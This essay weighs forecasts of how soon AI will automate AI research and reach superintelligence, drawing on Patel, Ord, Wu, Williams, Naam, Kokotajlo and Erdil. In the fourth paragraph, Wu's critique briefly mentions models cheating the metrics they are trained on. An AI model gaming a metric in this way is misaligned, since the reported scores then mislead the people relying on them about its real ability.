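Patel's change of mind is a useful case because he had spent a year and a half arguing the other side. Early in 2026, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he forecast that AI would match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

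He begins with the use of AI inside the laboratories. Besides METR's estimate, he cites Anthropic's figure that Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. This spending reflects how much researchers wanted the agents but doesn't measure how much more they discovered.

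Patel then turns to mathematics, where models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium problem in 2026. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but points out that the models solved the Millennium problem without that ability. He thinks the gap matters less in AI research, where a laboratory needs to know that a training recipe works but often doesn't need to know why. Working through thousands of small conjectures might be a good way to improve a model, even though it would be a poor way to understand mathematics.

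The weak point is the idea that AI research is mostly a matter of raising scores. The critic Cindy Wu argued that raising a metric is easy compared with defining one that models can't cheat, and that defining such metrics is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replied that good metrics exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also commissioned a study of training data and network designs released from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains from data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without experts from other fields.

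That is a reasonable answer for pretraining, but it doesn't address the agents that Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested in the summer, which ran hundreds of experiments competently and then wrote papers that reviewers rejected. Patel could say that those were the models of mid-2026 and that conference papers are a poor proxy for better training recipes. His forecast would still depend on progress in AI research turning into ability in every field within about a year, which nobody has observed. He argues that the transformer, the network design behind language models, is a precedent, because researchers invented it to improve translation and it turned out to be good at nearly everything. But getting from the transformer to GPT-6 took nine years, and his forecast needs a similar spread of ability to happen much faster.

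Patel concedes to the sceptics that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of an industry that makes up about 1 per cent of the economy. A sceptic could agree with both points and still reject his forecast. His view of what models can do now is nearly separate from his view of 2030, and he has mostly changed his mind about 2030.

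### Right about the direction, wrong about the speed?

Williams also separates where AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. The boldest forecasters, whom he affectionately calls the crazy AI people, hold that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each claim combines direction with speed and scale. Williams doubts the speed and scale, partly because extraordinary things rarely happen, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence.

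But he thinks responsible sceptics must stop calling the models fancy autocomplete and stop assuming that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. He knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the bold forecasters may be right, and governments should take that possibility seriously. He also thinks it would be hugely important if the forecasters were right about the direction, even if all their dates were wrong.

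One reply is that "directionally correct" is too easy a standard, since predicting growth in anything that grew is enough to meet it. What a government should do about superintelligence depends a great deal on whether it arrives in 2028 or 2045, so a forecaster needs to get the timing right to be useful. Richard Ngo, whom Lambert quotes, expects the people now preparing for an intelligence explosion within a few years to turn out "directionally correct" too, but he doesn't mean this as unqualified praise.

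The other side replies that bold forecasters have lately been good on speed too. If events have really moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, it was less wrong than most of the people who laughed at it. The general presumption against extraordinary claims has also been a poor guide in recent years, as Caplan found after relying on a version of it to bet against AI.

Doubts about speed have better support in data from ordinary work. Naam found that task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were longer than those in OpenAI's own work. The gap was wider at Google, where the extrapolations were 41 times too long. Task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too long for both companies. The lengths measured at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Some gap was to be expected because real tasks are messier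 than METR's, but a widening gap is a problem for anyone who uses the benchmark curve to predict dates.

That evidence and METR's report support different conclusions, and people who know both still disagree. On 27 November, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower change. Patel had planned a debate but found that they agreed much more than he expected. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50. Both thought the difference was not huge and that either figure was high enough to call for a serious plan.

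They differ much more in what they expect to see next. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil is right about the laundry robots, Brooks and LeCun will have something to concede, and Kokotajlo's forecast may prove too early.
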